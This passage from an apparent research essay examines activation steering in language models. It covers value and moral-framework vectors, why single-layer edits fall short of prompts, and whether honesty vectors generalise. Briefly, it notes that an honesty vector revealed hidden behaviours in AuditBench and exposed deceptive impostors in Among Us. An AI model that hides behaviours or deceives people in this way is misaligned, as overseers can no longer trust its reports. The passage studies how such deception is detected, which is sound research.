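In Shi's ten pairs of questions, steering changed only the answers about rules, which also suggests that rules can be steered separately. Abootorabi and colleagues removed what all 20 value vectors share by subtracting their average, and the remaining vectors still followed the circular arrangement the theory predicts. The match was closer in larger models and weaker after chat training. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the rank correlation for contrastive activation addition was 0.46 in the pretrained version and 0.24 in the chat version. Xu and Sun tested only chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so frameworks may separate better in larger ones.

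Researchers could test for a handle directly by training a single vector to separate the frameworks as well as possible at a given layer, then trying it on new dilemmas. If such vectors failed at every layer, the models would very probably lack a simple handle. A success would need careful interpretation, since vectors optimised for an output can be shortcuts, as the three optimisation methods in *Steering Geometry* suggest.

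The remaining explanation is that one edit at one layer cannot carry a value. The replacement experiment is the best evidence for this, because even inserting the correct activations at every layer of one token did not reproduce the prompt's effect. Herbster and colleagues also found that honesty steering worked much better when they edited the prompt's tokens as well as the reply's. The tone vectors are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, since a single edit carried part of a tone.

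This explanation predicts that edits at many tokens would do better. Researchers could append blank tokens to a neutral prompt and replace their activations at every layer with those the instruction's tokens would have had. If that restored the separation, they could leave layers or tokens out of the edit one at a time to find which are necessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the blank tokens might not work like real ones. Researchers could also use Xu and Sun's scoring to judge answers from Yuan and colleagues' method, which edits several parts of the model. Under that scoring, a method that changes only the framework's name would gain nothing.

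Mixed contrast data are the best current explanation for why the Kantian and utilitarian vectors behaved alike. The limits of a single edit are the best current explanation for why a cleaner direction still worked much less well than a prompt. Both explanations rest on tests of additive edits, using a handful of English dilemmas and scores from two model judges. Trained and non-linear edits have not been tested.

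### Whether honesty vectors escape the objection

Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector worked on problems quite unlike the 50 scenarios it came from, so its effect can't depend on the wording or subjects of those scenarios. It also avoids the fault in the framework vectors, because its honest and dishonest examples both follow an instruction, whereas Xu and Sun subtracted activations under a neutral instruction. The honesty vector is therefore closer to d than to s + d.

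Even if a vector works in new settings, it may represent a trait related to honesty that happens to help in all of them. The honest answers in the 50 scenarios are all admissions, so a vector for admitting fault would do equally well on them. It might also reveal hidden behaviours in AuditBench and expose the impostors in Among Us. It would explain less of the gain on MASK, where most honest answers state a fact rather than confess something. The MASK results are therefore the strongest evidence that the vector represents more than a readiness to confess, although a tendency to ignore the assigned role could still explain part of them.

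Researchers could apply the competing-target test here by building a confession vector in the same way and scoring both vectors on cases where honesty and confession lead to different answers. For example, a user might blame the model for a security flaw that somebody else introduced. An honesty vector should make the model deny responsibility even if its system prompt tells it to apologise for everything, while a confession vector should make it accept the blame. The model can also honestly decline to reveal a secret it has good reason to keep, so a vector that makes it disclose the secret is acting on openness rather than honesty.

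No published experiment has compared an honesty vector in this way with a matched vector for a closely related concept. The honesty vectors have passed a harder test of generalisation than the one that was used on the framework vectors, but they have not yet been given the specificity test that the framework vectors failed.
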